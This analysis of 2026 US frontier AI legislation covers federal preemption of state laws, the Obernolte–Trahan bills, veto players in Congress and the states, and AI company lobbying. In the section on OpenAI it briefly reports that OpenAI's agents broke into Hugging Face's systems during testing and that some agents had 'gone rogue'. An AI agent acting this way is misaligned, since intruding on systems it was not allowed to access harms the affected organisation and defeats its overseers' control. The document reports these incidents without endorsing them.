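The commission's theory of implied preemption works in some cases. If a state required a company to mislead its customers, the company couldn't obey both that requirement and the federal ban on deceptive practices, so a court would strike down the state requirement. The theory is much harder to apply to a state law that makes developers publish a safety framework or report incidents, because a company can do either without deceiving anyone. Courts also strike down state laws that obstruct the purpose of a federal statute, but Congress hasn't passed a frontier safety statute that these state laws could obstruct.

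The White House's argument about interstate commerce is mostly a reason for Congress to act. Judges occasionally strike down state laws that burden interstate commerce too heavily, even when Congress has passed nothing on the subject. But the Justice Department would have to defeat state laws in court one at a time, and a state that lost could pass a narrower law.

EPIC's executive director, Alan Butler, wrote four days after the executive order that the President lacks the authority to "eliminate" state laws. EPIC made the same objection in July in comments to the FTC, quoted by Broadband Breakfast: "The FTC does not have the authority to preempt state law." EPIC probably has the stronger argument on frontier safety laws, although no court has settled the question.

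Federal pressure can influence state legislatures even without preempting their laws. In February 2026, a White House office wrote to the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a frontier AI bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator, and considered it "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Illinois, however, passed its frontier law about half a year after the executive order. A state legislature can therefore ignore the administration if it is willing to risk a lawsuit and some broadband money, and only a federal statute would remove that option.

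### Three ways to write the clause

In 2026 Representatives Obernolte and Trahan proposed federal safety duties in exchange for preemption. LawAI reports that Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat to join him before Trahan agreed. She wrote that the announcement of Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusually strong hacking abilities, had helped persuade her.

#### The three-year freeze

The June discussion draft of the Great American AI Act would have barred states for three years from making or enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. States could have kept general laws, such as those on civil rights and product liability, and laws about how people use or deploy AI.

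The *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office sorts the affected state laws into two groups. It says the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, because federal law would take over similar duties. It would "preempt" a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of another California law on watermarking AI-generated images, audio and video. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) points out that the draft makes no such distinction. In either case, states would have lost the power to enforce their own version.

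Some of the draft's replacements were weaker than the state rules. The draft gave companies 15 days to report most critical incidents, the same as California, but New York and Illinois chose 72 hours. It would also have replaced the watermarking mandate with voluntary standards. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, told the Washington Examiner that the draft traded away state child safety, civil rights and consumer laws "for nothing in return". That goes too far, since the draft imposed new federal duties and expressly preserved civil rights law.

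Her worry about how far the clause would reach was more reasonable, because many state laws don't separate development from deployment. The Future of Privacy Forum gives the example of a chatbot law, which would probably survive if it covered only how a company offers the chatbot to the public. But if complying meant retraining the model, a court might decide that the law regulates development.

On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, signed a letter opposing the freeze. They warned that the industry would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court", according to Broadband Breakfast.

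#### "New substantive obligations"

Section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act would limit state laws only on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. No state could "adopt or enforce" a law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in those areas. State rules on child protection and on the government's own use of AI would survive, as would general laws that don't target AI developers.

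The July text is much narrower than the June clause, but the sponsors removed the three-year limit and set no end date. Keith reports that Fiefia criticized the bill's three-year preemption provision at a panel in December, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI". By his reasoning, having no end date is worse.

The meaning of "new" in the clause could be disputed. Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes the clause as aimed at the California, New York and Illinois laws. But California's law has been in force since January 2026, and the state could argue that obligations older than the Act are not "new". The companies would answer that "new" means anything beyond the federal duties.

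Judges used to presume that Congress had not meant to displace state law unless it made that purpose clear. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Supreme Court held in 2016 that this presumption no longer applies when a statute contains an express preemption clause. California therefore couldn't rely on the presumption if a federal statute contained such a clause.

If the companies won, California's requirement to publish a safety framework would lapse as soon as the Act took effect, a year before the federal requirement began. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) raised a similar problem with the licensed verifiers, because it expects that market to take years to develop, while preemption would be immediate.

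ARI also feared that the clause would override laws protecting patients and consumers, and the text partly supports this. The Act's duties fall only on frontier developers, but Section 9 defines a developer as anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model, with no minimum size. Its definition of incident reporting covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", whether or not they could lead to a catastrophe. If a state required the maker of a small diagnostic model to report dangerous errors, its law could be void even though no federal duty applied to that company.

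The bill does let state attorneys general opt in to receive reports and sue for federal penalties. But if the U.S. Attorney General sued over the same violations, a state's case would have to pause. States could therefore act if the federal government did nothing, but not if it brought a weak case.

#### A federal floor

Trahan's November revision would spare "more protective" state laws, and much depends on how it defines them. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that she has not released the full text.

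Suppose a state requires incident reports within 24 hours, but only when someone has been hurt, and a federal law allows 72 hours but also covers stolen model weights. The state law is stricter on the deadline but covers fewer kinds of incidents. A judge who compared the two laws as a whole might throw out the state law, while one who compared them provision by provision might keep its deadline. Companies would want to know which method applies before they accepted a federal minimum that states could exceed.

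| | 2025 moratorium | Great American AI Act, June 2026 | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Trahan's revision, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State laws it would displace | Most laws restricting AI models, AI systems or automated decisions | Laws specifically regulating AI model development | "New substantive obligations" on developers in three areas of frontier safety | Laws less protective than the bill |
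| How long | Ten years, then five in a compromise | Three years | No end date | Full text unreleased |
| Federal safety duties in return | None | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### An invented bargain

Two groups can both want a federal law and still end up without one, as an example with made-up numbers shows. In the example, Congress contains a Uniformity group and a States group, and either can block any bill. Three states have strict laws on frontier AI. Each law takes 2 points from the Uniformity group, because companies have to comply with it separately, and gives the States group 1 point of protection.

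A bill with light federal duties lowers the Uniformity group's score by 2 points and raises the States group's by 2. The bill removes the three state laws if it acts as a ceiling, but leaves them all in place if it acts as a floor, because they are stricter than the bill.

| Outcome | Uniformity group | States group |
|---|---|---|
| Light federal ceiling | −2 | 2 |
| No federal law | −6 | 3 |
| Light federal floor | −8 | 5 |

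The Uniformity group ranks the ceiling first, no law second and the floor last. The States group has the opposite ranking. Neither law passes because each group blocks the one it ranks last. The States group would get 2 points under the ceiling and 3 with no law, while the Uniformity group would get −8 under the floor and −6 with no law.

#### Concessions that would produce a deal

The simplest concession is to make the federal duties stronger. Suppose that doubling them doubles both their burden on the Uniformity group and their benefit to the States group. A ceiling bill would then give the Uniformity group −4 and the States group 4, so both would do better than with no federal law. The same is true for any federal duties worth between 3 and 6 points.

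An end date could also produce a deal. Suppose the light ceiling lasts three years and then becomes a floor, and both groups look six years ahead. The Uniformity group gets −2 points a year for three years and −8 a year for the next three, a total of −30, compared with −36 under no law. The States group gets 2 a year and then 5, or 21 in total, compared with 18 under no law. But if the States group looks only three years ahead, it expects 6 points from the deal and 9 from no law, so it refuses. It also refuses if it expects Congress to keep renewing the ceiling.

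A strong floor displaces all three state laws if its duties, worth 4 points, are stricter than theirs. The immediate result is then the same as under the strong ceiling, with −4 for one group and 4 for the other. The groups disagree only about whether states may pass stricter laws later.

#### Would more state laws break the deadlock?

In this example, a deal does not become easier as states pass more laws, even though technology companies often complain about the number of them. If three more states pass equally valuable laws, the Uniformity group loses 12 points without a federal law, so it wants a ceiling more. But the States group now gets 6 points from the state laws, so it has more to lose. Even the strong ceiling that worked before no longer satisfies it, because that ceiling is worth only 4 points. A deal now requires federal duties worth between 6 and 12 points.

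The result changes if the new laws copy existing ones. A fourth state that copies the first three may add paperwork but little safety, since companies already follow those rules. If three copies add costs but no protection, having no federal law gives the Uniformity group −12 and leaves the States group at 3. The strong ceiling then works again, and the Uniformity group should be willing to offer even more. The light ceiling still fails, however many copies there are, because the States group prefers 3 points to 2.

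A new danger could have a larger effect. If a model with alarming hacking abilities led the States group to value federal duties twice as much, the light ceiling would be worth 4 points and would pass. This result holds only if the danger makes federal rules more valuable relative to state ones, which is plausible for a national cyber threat.

### How well the example fits

Trahan's decision to join Obernolte fits the last case fairly well, since she cited Mythos. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, came close to stating the States group's condition when he told Roll Call that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

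ARI's position is less clear. Its president, Brad Carson, called the preemption in the June draft a "generational mistake", which sounds like opposition on any terms. In July he welcomed some of the changes and complained about the start date, the loose drafting and the missing end date, all of which the sponsors could fix. ARI might therefore accept preemption on the right terms, but people also raise such objections to bills they hope to stop.

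On the other side, Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, told the December panel that "preemption for its own sake is not really an objective" and that the aim is a harmonized national approach, as Keith reports. Butler, of EPIC, said on the same panel that Congress should find the strongest state protections and match them, and leave direct conflicts to the courts. Both positions are compatible with a strong federal minimum, because if Congress matched the strictest states, companies would have something close to a single rulebook, at least until a state went further.

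In the example, the Uniformity group wins the States group's consent by agreeing to stronger duties, but the White House has asked for a "minimally burdensome" standard. A President who dislikes those duties can veto the bill, and a Democratic Congress could not override him without Republican votes. The administration opposed Fiefia's bill, which had much in common with the FRONTIER Act. This suggests that the administration objects to the duties themselves as well as to having fifty versions of them.

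At the panel, Fiefia said the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and states should keep control of subjects such as children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act divides responsibility roughly that way. But he also plans to bring back his Utah bill, and Section 9 would block much of it, so he may want federal leadership only once Congress has done something he can trust.

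The two groups don't divide along party lines either. Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, supports the July bill because it would set uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork", according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte. Many of the lawmakers who refuse to give up state laws are Republicans, as the 2025 Senate vote showed.

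The example also treats the value of having no law as fixed, but the Democrats' victory on 3 November probably changed it. If no law passes this month, they now have a chance to write their own bill next year. Trahan moved from a ceiling to a floor 16 days after the election. The timing suggests that the result strengthened her bargaining position, although safety groups had been pressing her to change the clause since June. Republicans now have more reason to accept a compromise before January, though Obernolte had not done so by 1 December.

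### The December 2026 defense bill

The defense bill is the last obvious vehicle for preemption in this Congress, but there is little sign that anyone is using it. Lau and colleagues' account of the push to add AI provisions to this year's bill describes only restrictions on chip exports. A year earlier, Scalise and Trump publicly called for preemption while negotiators were still writing that year's bill. Broadband Breakfast reported no comparable campaign in its late-November coverage of the dispute, and expected the next round to be over Trahan's bill in the new Congress. A few negotiators could still add a clause to the defense bill at the last moment, but they would need to win over senators from both parties who rejected the idea twice in 2025.

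## Which office-holders can stop a bill, and who has done so?

The political scientist George Tsebelis uses the term "veto player" for any person or group that must agree before a law can change, such as a president or a majority of a legislature. Every veto player must prefer a new law to the existing one, so adding another veto player never makes change easier. Adding one makes no difference if the new player has the same preferences as an existing one.

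Under the Constitution, the House, the Senate and the President can each stop a federal bill, though Congress can override the President's veto. The Senate's cloture rule also lets any 41 senators keep most bills from a final vote.

Party leaders and committee chairs also nearly have a veto. The Speaker of the House and the Senate majority leader control what reaches the floor, and chairs decide which bills get a hearing. Their colleagues can override them. In the House, for example, 218 members can sign a discharge petition to pull a bill out of committee. But members of the majority rarely defy their own leaders this way, so a chair's refusal usually holds.

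It is hard to tell who has used these powers, because leaders and chairs can stop a bill by doing nothing. A president who vetoes a bill has to return it with written objections, but a chair can leave a bill off the agenda without explaining whether they disliked it or had a full calendar. It therefore makes sense to call a bill blocked only if an office-holder said or did something to stop it, and to call the rest unscheduled. By that standard, the clearest cases of blocking come from state legislatures, and the White House was involved in several of them.

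### Utah's HB 286

Doug Fiefia's Utah bill was a fairly typical frontier safety bill. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) would have required developers to publish public safety plans, child protection plans and summaries of their risk assessments. Broadband Breakfast reports that the bill used the usual threshold of 10^26 operations and put its heaviest duties on companies earning at least $500 million a year. They would have had 15 days to report safety incidents to a state office. A committee of the Utah House of Representatives (2026) recommended the bill 8–0 on 27 January.

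Soon afterwards, White House officials began pressing Fiefia to drop the bill. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 15 February that they had spoken to him several times over the previous two weeks. According to its source, they offered no changes that would make the bill acceptable.

On 12 February the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs sent the majority leader of the Utah Senate a one-sentence letter, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026). The letter calls the bill "unfixable" and gives only one reason, that the bill "goes against the Administration's AI Agenda". KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026) reports that the bill's Senate sponsor, Michael McKell, said the White House had raised national security concerns, but he didn't explain them when reporters asked.

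The bill died in the Utah House without a final vote. The dated history in PRIA's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) shows that the House "circled" the bill, or put it on hold, on 5 February, a week before the letter. The House sent it back to the Rules Committee on 3 March and shelved it on 6 March. The Better Utah Institute's bill tracker also lists it in the House's file of bills that did not pass. UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026) instead says that the House majority leader, Casey Snider, moved to circle the bill days after the letter, and Broadband Breakfast wrongly reports that it died in the Utah Senate.

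The letter therefore can't have caused the hold. The private conversations could have, because they had begun by about the start of February. The letter may have discouraged the House from taking the bill up again in the three weeks that remained. Melissa McKay, who works for a Utah child-safety group, blamed "the mid-session attack memo" in an interview for Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026). She isn't neutral, but Utah House Speaker Mike Schultz said he understood the administration's concerns, which suggests the pressure had some effect. The White House probably helped to kill the bill, but it had no formal power to do so and needed Utah's House leaders to leave the bill on hold.

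Fifty Republican state lawmakers wrote to Trump to object to officials "seeking to pressure lawmakers in Utah and other states". Utah's governor, Spencer Cox, said states should regulate AI, although he seemed more willing to leave companies alone when they were developing models to compete with China than when they were selling chatbots to children. In June Fiefia beat a sitting Republican state senator in the primary for the senate seat with 69.5 percent of the vote, so the fight does not seem to have hurt him with Republican voters.

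### Tennessee, Nebraska and Florida

The best evidence of White House influence comes from Tennessee, because the bill's sponsor described it in public. State Senator Ken Yager, a Republican, had introduced a bill with safety and transparency duties like those in California and New York. At a committee hearing on 7 April, he said he had amended it "at the suggestion of the White House" after a phone call that morning. He said the new version covered "only chatbots" and no longer regulated a company just for being a frontier developer.

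A second Axios *Scoop* (2026), published two days later, reported a similar change in Nebraska, where Republican Tanya Storer's bill on AI risk management was also narrowed to chatbots. The evidence is weaker in this case because the sources are unnamed and Storer did not comment. A person familiar with the talks said they were part of broader conversations with the states about the President's priorities, and a White House official said the administration was "eager to work with partners".

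In Utah, the White House had reportedly refused to suggest any changes. By April it had found a version it could accept, which left out the duties on frontier developers. This makes it hard to believe that the administration is only worried about each state writing its own rules for chatbots.

In Florida, House Speaker Daniel Perez blocked an AI bill on his own authority. The state Senate passed the bill in March with Governor DeSantis's support. Perez then told reporters that he wouldn't bring it up and that he shared the White House's view of state AI laws. He may have reached that view without any pressure.

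### What the President has said about legislation

No AI safety bill has reached Trump, so he has never vetoed one, but his statements in September gave Congress a fairly good idea of what he would do if one did.

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower AI development, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. Two days later Trump wrote that the only "guardrails" AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (AP, *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails*, 2026). In another post that day he called the idea of AI destroying humanity "a HOAX" (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026).

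Some of his reasons were legal and economic. He said that the government already had enough power to regulate and prosecute technology companies, and that his administration had stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. He argued that holding AI back would help China, and claimed that China's president had just promised not to stand in AI's way. He also predicted that AI and data centers would do more for economic development than oil or the internet.

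The other reasons were about the people giving the warnings. RedState's *Trump* (2026) reproduces a post in which he asked when business leaders had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. He also described the opposition to AI and data centers as a "SICK conspiracy".

His point about existing powers bears most directly on legislation, since a new law would be pointless if those powers were enough. But part of his case was that he personally would use them well, and Congress can't count on that after his term ends in January 2029.

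Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) inferred from the president's remarks that he wouldn't sign a bill setting new rules for AI. That is reasonable, but he has not ruled out every statute. In March his White House asked Congress for a national standard that would displace state laws. The Accord came two weeks after the September posts, so he evidently tolerates safety measures that companies adopt voluntarily. He might sign a bill that puts light duties on companies and strongly preempts state laws, though many Democrats have already rejected that trade.

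A likely veto can stop a bill well before it reaches the President. Congressional leaders have limited floor time and little reason to spend it on a bill that would divide their party and then be vetoed.

### The bills that nobody scheduled

In Congress, Speaker Mike Johnson, a Louisiana Republican, came closest to a public refusal. On 13 September he told CNN that Congress should "not smother American innovation" with overly burdensome rules. Solender reported that Johnson had signaled the House would do nothing on AI before a six-week recess that ended after the election. This was only a delay, but it meant the House would be away from Washington in the weeks after the loudest public warnings of the year.

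The FRONTIER Act did not get the hearing it needed in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, whose chairman is Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican. In June the majority leader, Steve Scalise, said he would look to Guthrie's committee for AI legislation rather than to Obernolte, according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026). Obernolte therefore had no control over his bill's progress. Guthrie may have opposed the bill or wanted to write his own, and the lack of a hearing fits either explanation.

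The House Science Committee cleared eleven bills in July, but only House leaders could give them floor time. Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, complained in September that he hadn't "seen a serious AI bill come to the floor yet", Saxena reported.

In the Senate, most AI bills depend on Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill on federal testing has been in the committee since September 2025. A year later, they wrote to congressional leaders asking for a vote and warning that "industry-led evaluations are not enough."

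The evidence that Cruz blocked their bill is mixed. He led the push for a moratorium on state laws in 2025, but in September 2026 he was also negotiating a safety bill with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. The negotiators were considering a "duty of care", according to Reuters, citing a Senate aide and a lobbyist. The Commerce Secretary could have asked developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and could have sent government auditors to test their products. The negotiators also discussed letting the government ask a federal court to block the release of an unsafe model. The same part of the bill would have barred states from enforcing their own laws on some of the same risks.

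That would have been a substantial law, and Thune said publicly that Congress could guard against the most serious threats without losing the AI race. So Cruz may have left Hawley's bill alone because he preferred the one he was working on. After the Senate talks stalled at the end of September, neither bill was advancing. In November Cruz said he hoped the parties could find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk" in the next Congress, when he will no longer be chairman.

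### House Democrats and the June draft

Democrats also helped to stop a bill, though they had no formal power to block one in the House. The House Democrats' AI commission rejected the Great American AI Act on 4 June, the same day Obernolte and Trahan released the draft. The commission's leaders, Ted Lieu, Valerie Foushee and Josh Gottheimer, said it did "not meet the enormity of the moment" and could not be the basis for "productive dialogue".

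The response was unusually harsh for a draft that the sponsors had published to get comments. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) points out that Lieu had even co-chaired a bipartisan AI task force with Obernolte. The commission said that many of the groups it had consulted agreed with it. The AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, and the American Civil Liberties Union both opposed the draft's preemption of state laws.

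A few days later, Lieu said the commission's statement "only speaks for itself" and does not commit the party's leaders. Some Democrats disagreed with the statement, and Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia and Scott Peters of California supported the draft along with two Republicans.

The rejection still mattered because Republicans held 53 Senate seats and needed seven Democrats for cloture, so a House bill that most Democrats opposed was unlikely to pass the Senate. The commission's members also had little to lose by waiting. Lieu said they would have their own framework ready by the end of the year "for when Democrats are in control next year". If he was confident that Democrats would win in November, he had good reason to reject a compromise in June, whatever he thought of the text.

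### The dispute over a new AI committee

Since the election, Democrats have argued about who should write the next bill. Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, proposed a select committee on AI, a panel that a chamber sets up for a single subject. "There's a perception that we haven't done anything," he said, according to WFTV. He withheld his endorsement in the race for Senate Democratic leader and wrote to both candidates, Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, asking for a plan from "day one".

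Van Hollen said he favored a joint committee of both chambers, because AI affects so many parts of life. Ron Wyden of Oregon, who will chair the Finance Committee, wanted to "see the specifics" first. Cruz said taking the subject away from his committee and others "makes no sense". In the House, Lieu had privately suggested a bipartisan select committee to Democratic leaders in September. In October, Hakeem Jeffries, the party's choice for Speaker, declined to rule one out. However, Lau and colleagues cite a November Semafor report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against the idea to protect their jurisdictions.

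Whether a new committee would help depends on its powers. The Great American AI Act would have gone to as many as eight House committees. A select committee that took over their authority on AI would replace eight chairs with one. If it shared that authority, it would add a ninth chair, and if it could only investigate, the eight chairs would keep all their power. The House gave its select committee on China only investigative powers in 2023, so that committee can hold hearings and publish reports but can't send a bill to the floor.

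Incoming chairs have an obvious interest in keeping their jurisdiction, but their concern about delay is fair. A new committee needs members, staff and rules before it can act, and several existing committees already have AI proposals on hand.

On 1 December Senate Democrats reelected Schumer as their leader by 38 votes to 12. He hasn't said whether he wants a new select committee. A spokeswoman said in November that he was working with the incoming heads of committees on an AI agenda, so he will probably leave the work to them. Scripps News' *Senate Democrats stick with Schumer despite leadership challenge* says the majority leader plays a key role in setting the Senate's agenda and assigning Democrats to committees. If he wants a select committee, his support will matter a lot.

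### What the November election changed

Democrats won both chambers on 3 November. By 1 December they had at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, with three of the 435 unaccounted for. They gained nine seats in the Senate, where they will have a 56–44 majority, counting the independents who sit with them.

AI was an issue in the campaign. Lau and colleagues report an NBC exit poll in which most voters said AI and data centers mattered a great deal in their choice of candidate. Crowell & Moring cite an exit poll, probably the same one, in which 56 percent called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress.

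The question behind the 56 percent figure combined AI with data centers, so the figure doesn't show that 56 percent of voters want a frontier safety law. Many people oppose data centers because of their effect on electricity bills and local water supplies, and voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict them. A voter worried about power bills could have given the same answer as one worried about an AI-designed virus. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked about regulation more directly in an earlier survey, which Hendrix cites, and found that 65 percent of Americans, including 53 percent of Republicans, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. The survey result doesn't show which rules they would support.

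The new majorities can pass a bill in the House without any Republican votes. The next table shows how many Republican votes they would need at the other steps if every Democrat votes yes and nobody is absent.

| Step | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed | Share of Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloture in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 | 9% |
| Veto override in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 | 25% |
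| Veto override in the House | 290 | 259 | 31 | 18% |

If Democrats also won the three remaining House seats, they would need 28 House Republicans to override a veto. A Republican who stayed home would make an override slightly easier, because it takes two-thirds of the members who vote. In a Senate cloture vote, staying home has the same effect as voting no, because cloture normally takes three-fifths of the whole Senate.

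A narrow bill could realistically win the support of four Republican senators. Hawley has sponsored legislation stricter than the FRONTIER Act, and Thune and Cruz have said they want Congress to do something about catastrophic risk. They might insist on preemption, which could lose the bill Democratic votes.

Overriding a veto is much harder. At least five House Republicans led or co-led proposals on frontier AI in 2026, and Democrats would need about six times that many Republicans to vote against their own President. The Senate voted 99 to 1 against the moratorium in 2025, which shows that Republicans will sometimes reject an idea the White House likes, but removing a provision from a bill is much easier than overriding a veto.

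### Who can still stop a bill in January

Democrats will take over the offices that control the schedule. Trump will keep the veto, and Senate Republicans will gain the power to filibuster, which Democrats have had.

| Who can stop a bill | Until 3 January 2027 | In the new Congress |
|---|---|---|
| President | Trump | Trump |
| Speaker of the House | Johnson (R) | Jeffries (D), if the House elects him |
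| House committee chairs | Republicans, including Guthrie | Democrats |
| Senate majority leader | Thune (R) | Schumer (D) |
| Chair of Senate Commerce | Cruz (R) | A Democrat, probably Cantwell |
| Senate minority | 47 Democrats | 44 Republicans, if at least 41 agree |

A Democratic bill should no longer die for lack of a hearing, but a Democratic chair who prefers another plan could still hold it up. Trahan, Lieu, Gottheimer, Cantwell and Warner all have their own plans, and some of their colleagues want to go much further. Abdul El-Sayed, the senator-elect from Michigan, has proposed banning both superintelligence and recursive self-improvement.

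Some Democrats want to weaken the Republican minority by changing the filibuster. Van Hollen supports changing the Senate rules, and Schumer said the caucus would discuss abolishing or reforming the filibuster at length, according to The Korea Times' *Schumer defeats leftist challenge to lead US Senate Democrats* (2026). With 56 votes, Democrats could lose five of their own and still change the rules. But this would do little for AI safety as long as Trump is president. If he opposes a bill, it needs 67 senators to override his veto, with or without the filibuster. If he supports one, four Republican senators will probably support it too. In the terms of Tsebelis's theory, the president makes the Republican minority redundant as a veto player.

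Schumer has also said that Democrats could act without Republicans through budget reconciliation, which avoids cloture (Smith and Worcester, 2026, *Senate Democrats reelect Schumer as leader, turning back Van Hollen challenge*). Reconciliation wouldn't suit a frontier safety law, because Senate rules let any senator object to a provision whose effect on the budget is merely incidental to its purpose. A duty to publish a safety framework would almost certainly be open to that objection. Congress could use reconciliation to pay for government testing of models, but Trump could veto that as well.

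After Schumer's reelection, Trump told reporters that Democratic senators "want to make deals, and we want to make deals too". He mentioned health care but nothing specific about AI. Unless he changes his mind about new rules, Democrats have to write a bill he would accept or find enough Republicans to override his veto.

Congress overrode Trump only once in his first term, in January 2021, after he vetoed the annual defense bill. The Senate vote was 81 to 13. Republicans who would not defy him over an AI bill might defy him again to protect the military's budget, which makes the next defense bill an attractive place for an AI safety provision.

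## What have AI companies and advocacy groups done to the bills?

Companies and advocacy groups can stop a federal bill only by persuading an office-holder to do it or helping elect one who will. In 2026 they wanted very different things, and the June draft of the Great American AI Act upset nearly all of them. Groups representing industry, civil society and labor opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner.

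### OpenAI's changing position

OpenAI has changed its position on federal safety rules since 2023. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate hearing that the government should license the most capable models. In March 2025 Chris Lehane, who runs the company's political work, proposed to the White House that companies work with the government on a "purely voluntary and optional basis" (Lehane, 2025). Companies that took part would share what they knew about risks and capabilities, and in return they would get protection from state rules on frontier model security, such as those in SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed in 2024.

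Lehane argued that states could enforce their laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones, and he counted 781 AI bills proposed in the states that year. The proposed deal would have been generous to the companies, because the government would have gained no power to make them do anything.

Eighteen months later, on 9 September 2026, OpenAI's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) called for "mandatory, capability-based national AI safety regulation" and urged Congress to pass it before adjourning. The few laboratories at the frontier would face common requirements for testing, independent assessment, cybersecurity and incident reporting. If a model broke into an organization's systems during testing, as OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face in July, the developer would also have to tell that organization promptly.

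Much of this resembles the FRONTIER Act, but Lehane didn't endorse that bill or any other frontier safety bill in Congress. He wrote that OpenAI expected to support legislation that "materially raises the safety bar", so the company could still decide that a particular bill doesn't. He also left open whether a federal law should override stricter state laws, the question on which Obernolte and Trahan disagree.

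Lehane said the recent jump in capabilities had led OpenAI to support some state bills it had not endorsed before. The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* mentions that the company was also under pressure because some of its agents had gone rogue and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. A good test of the new position is whether OpenAI backs safety bills while they can still fail. Its September post endorsing four California bills is only weak evidence of that, because the legislature had already approved all four and Newsom signed two of them the same day.

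OpenAI's record in other state fights is mixed. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* describes a plan that Lehane calls "reverse federalism", in which OpenAI persuades several large states to pass similar laws that then work as a national standard. Lehane said he had particular success in shaping the California and New York laws through their governors. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a safety group, said OpenAI had worked to weaken both laws. Newsom's spokesperson denied that any single group had shaped his decisions. Lehane and Calvin agree that the company had influence, though both have reason to overstate it, Lehane as a lobbyist and Calvin as his opponent.

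OpenAI's conduct in Illinois is better evidence that the company has changed. It endorsed the state's frontier AI bill, which requires third-party audits, before the legislature passed it. Calvin had expected OpenAI to push for a version without audits and said he was pleasantly surprised. He had little reason to flatter the company, which had subpoenaed him the year before over his work on California's law.

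### What the other companies have asked for

Anthropic has generally asked for more regulation than its rivals. In June 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed the ten-year moratorium on state laws and asked for a federal transparency standard instead.

Google and Nvidia have been more concerned with preemption. In March 2025, Google asked the White House to support federal preemption of state laws affecting frontier models. That December, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said state-by-state regulation would bring the industry to a halt. Meta also complained of a patchwork of state rules when it set up a political committee in 2025 to spend on state elections. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, proposed licensing the most capable models in May 2023, well before preemption became the main dispute. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz has argued that governments should regulate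 harmful uses of AI but not its development.

These statements predate the 2026 bills, so they are a poor guide to which duties each company would now accept in exchange for preemption.

In November 2025, the chief economist of CCIA, a trade group, estimated that preempting state AI laws would be worth about $600 billion to the federal government through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, Broadband Breakfast reports. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on CCIA's own assumption about how much state laws slow adoption.

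CCIA has been vaguer about federal duties. Schruers welcomed the White House's legislative framework in March and warned that an "overly restrictive approach" could invite legal challenges. CCIA was not among the nine organizations that Trahan's office quoted praising the FRONTIER Act in July, though that doesn't mean it opposed the bill.

### Lobbying in Washington

Companies report every quarter how much they spend on federal lobbying and which subjects they raise. For July to September 2026, Nvidia reported $2.15 million, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Each was a company record. These figures total $5.79 million, but *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the government watchdog POGO, gives about $7.5 million for the same three companies.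 Infobae attributes the gap to different accounting methods. By POGO's count, their combined spending rose 61 percent in a year.

The older technology companies still spend more. Meta spent $5.9 million in the same quarter, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). That is slightly more than the other three companies reported combined. UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026) says Google regularly spends more than $3 million a quarter and Microsoft at least $2 million. But their budgets have hardly changed. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI nearly doubled its spending to $2.22 million and Anthropic nearly tripled its own to $3.53 million, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*.

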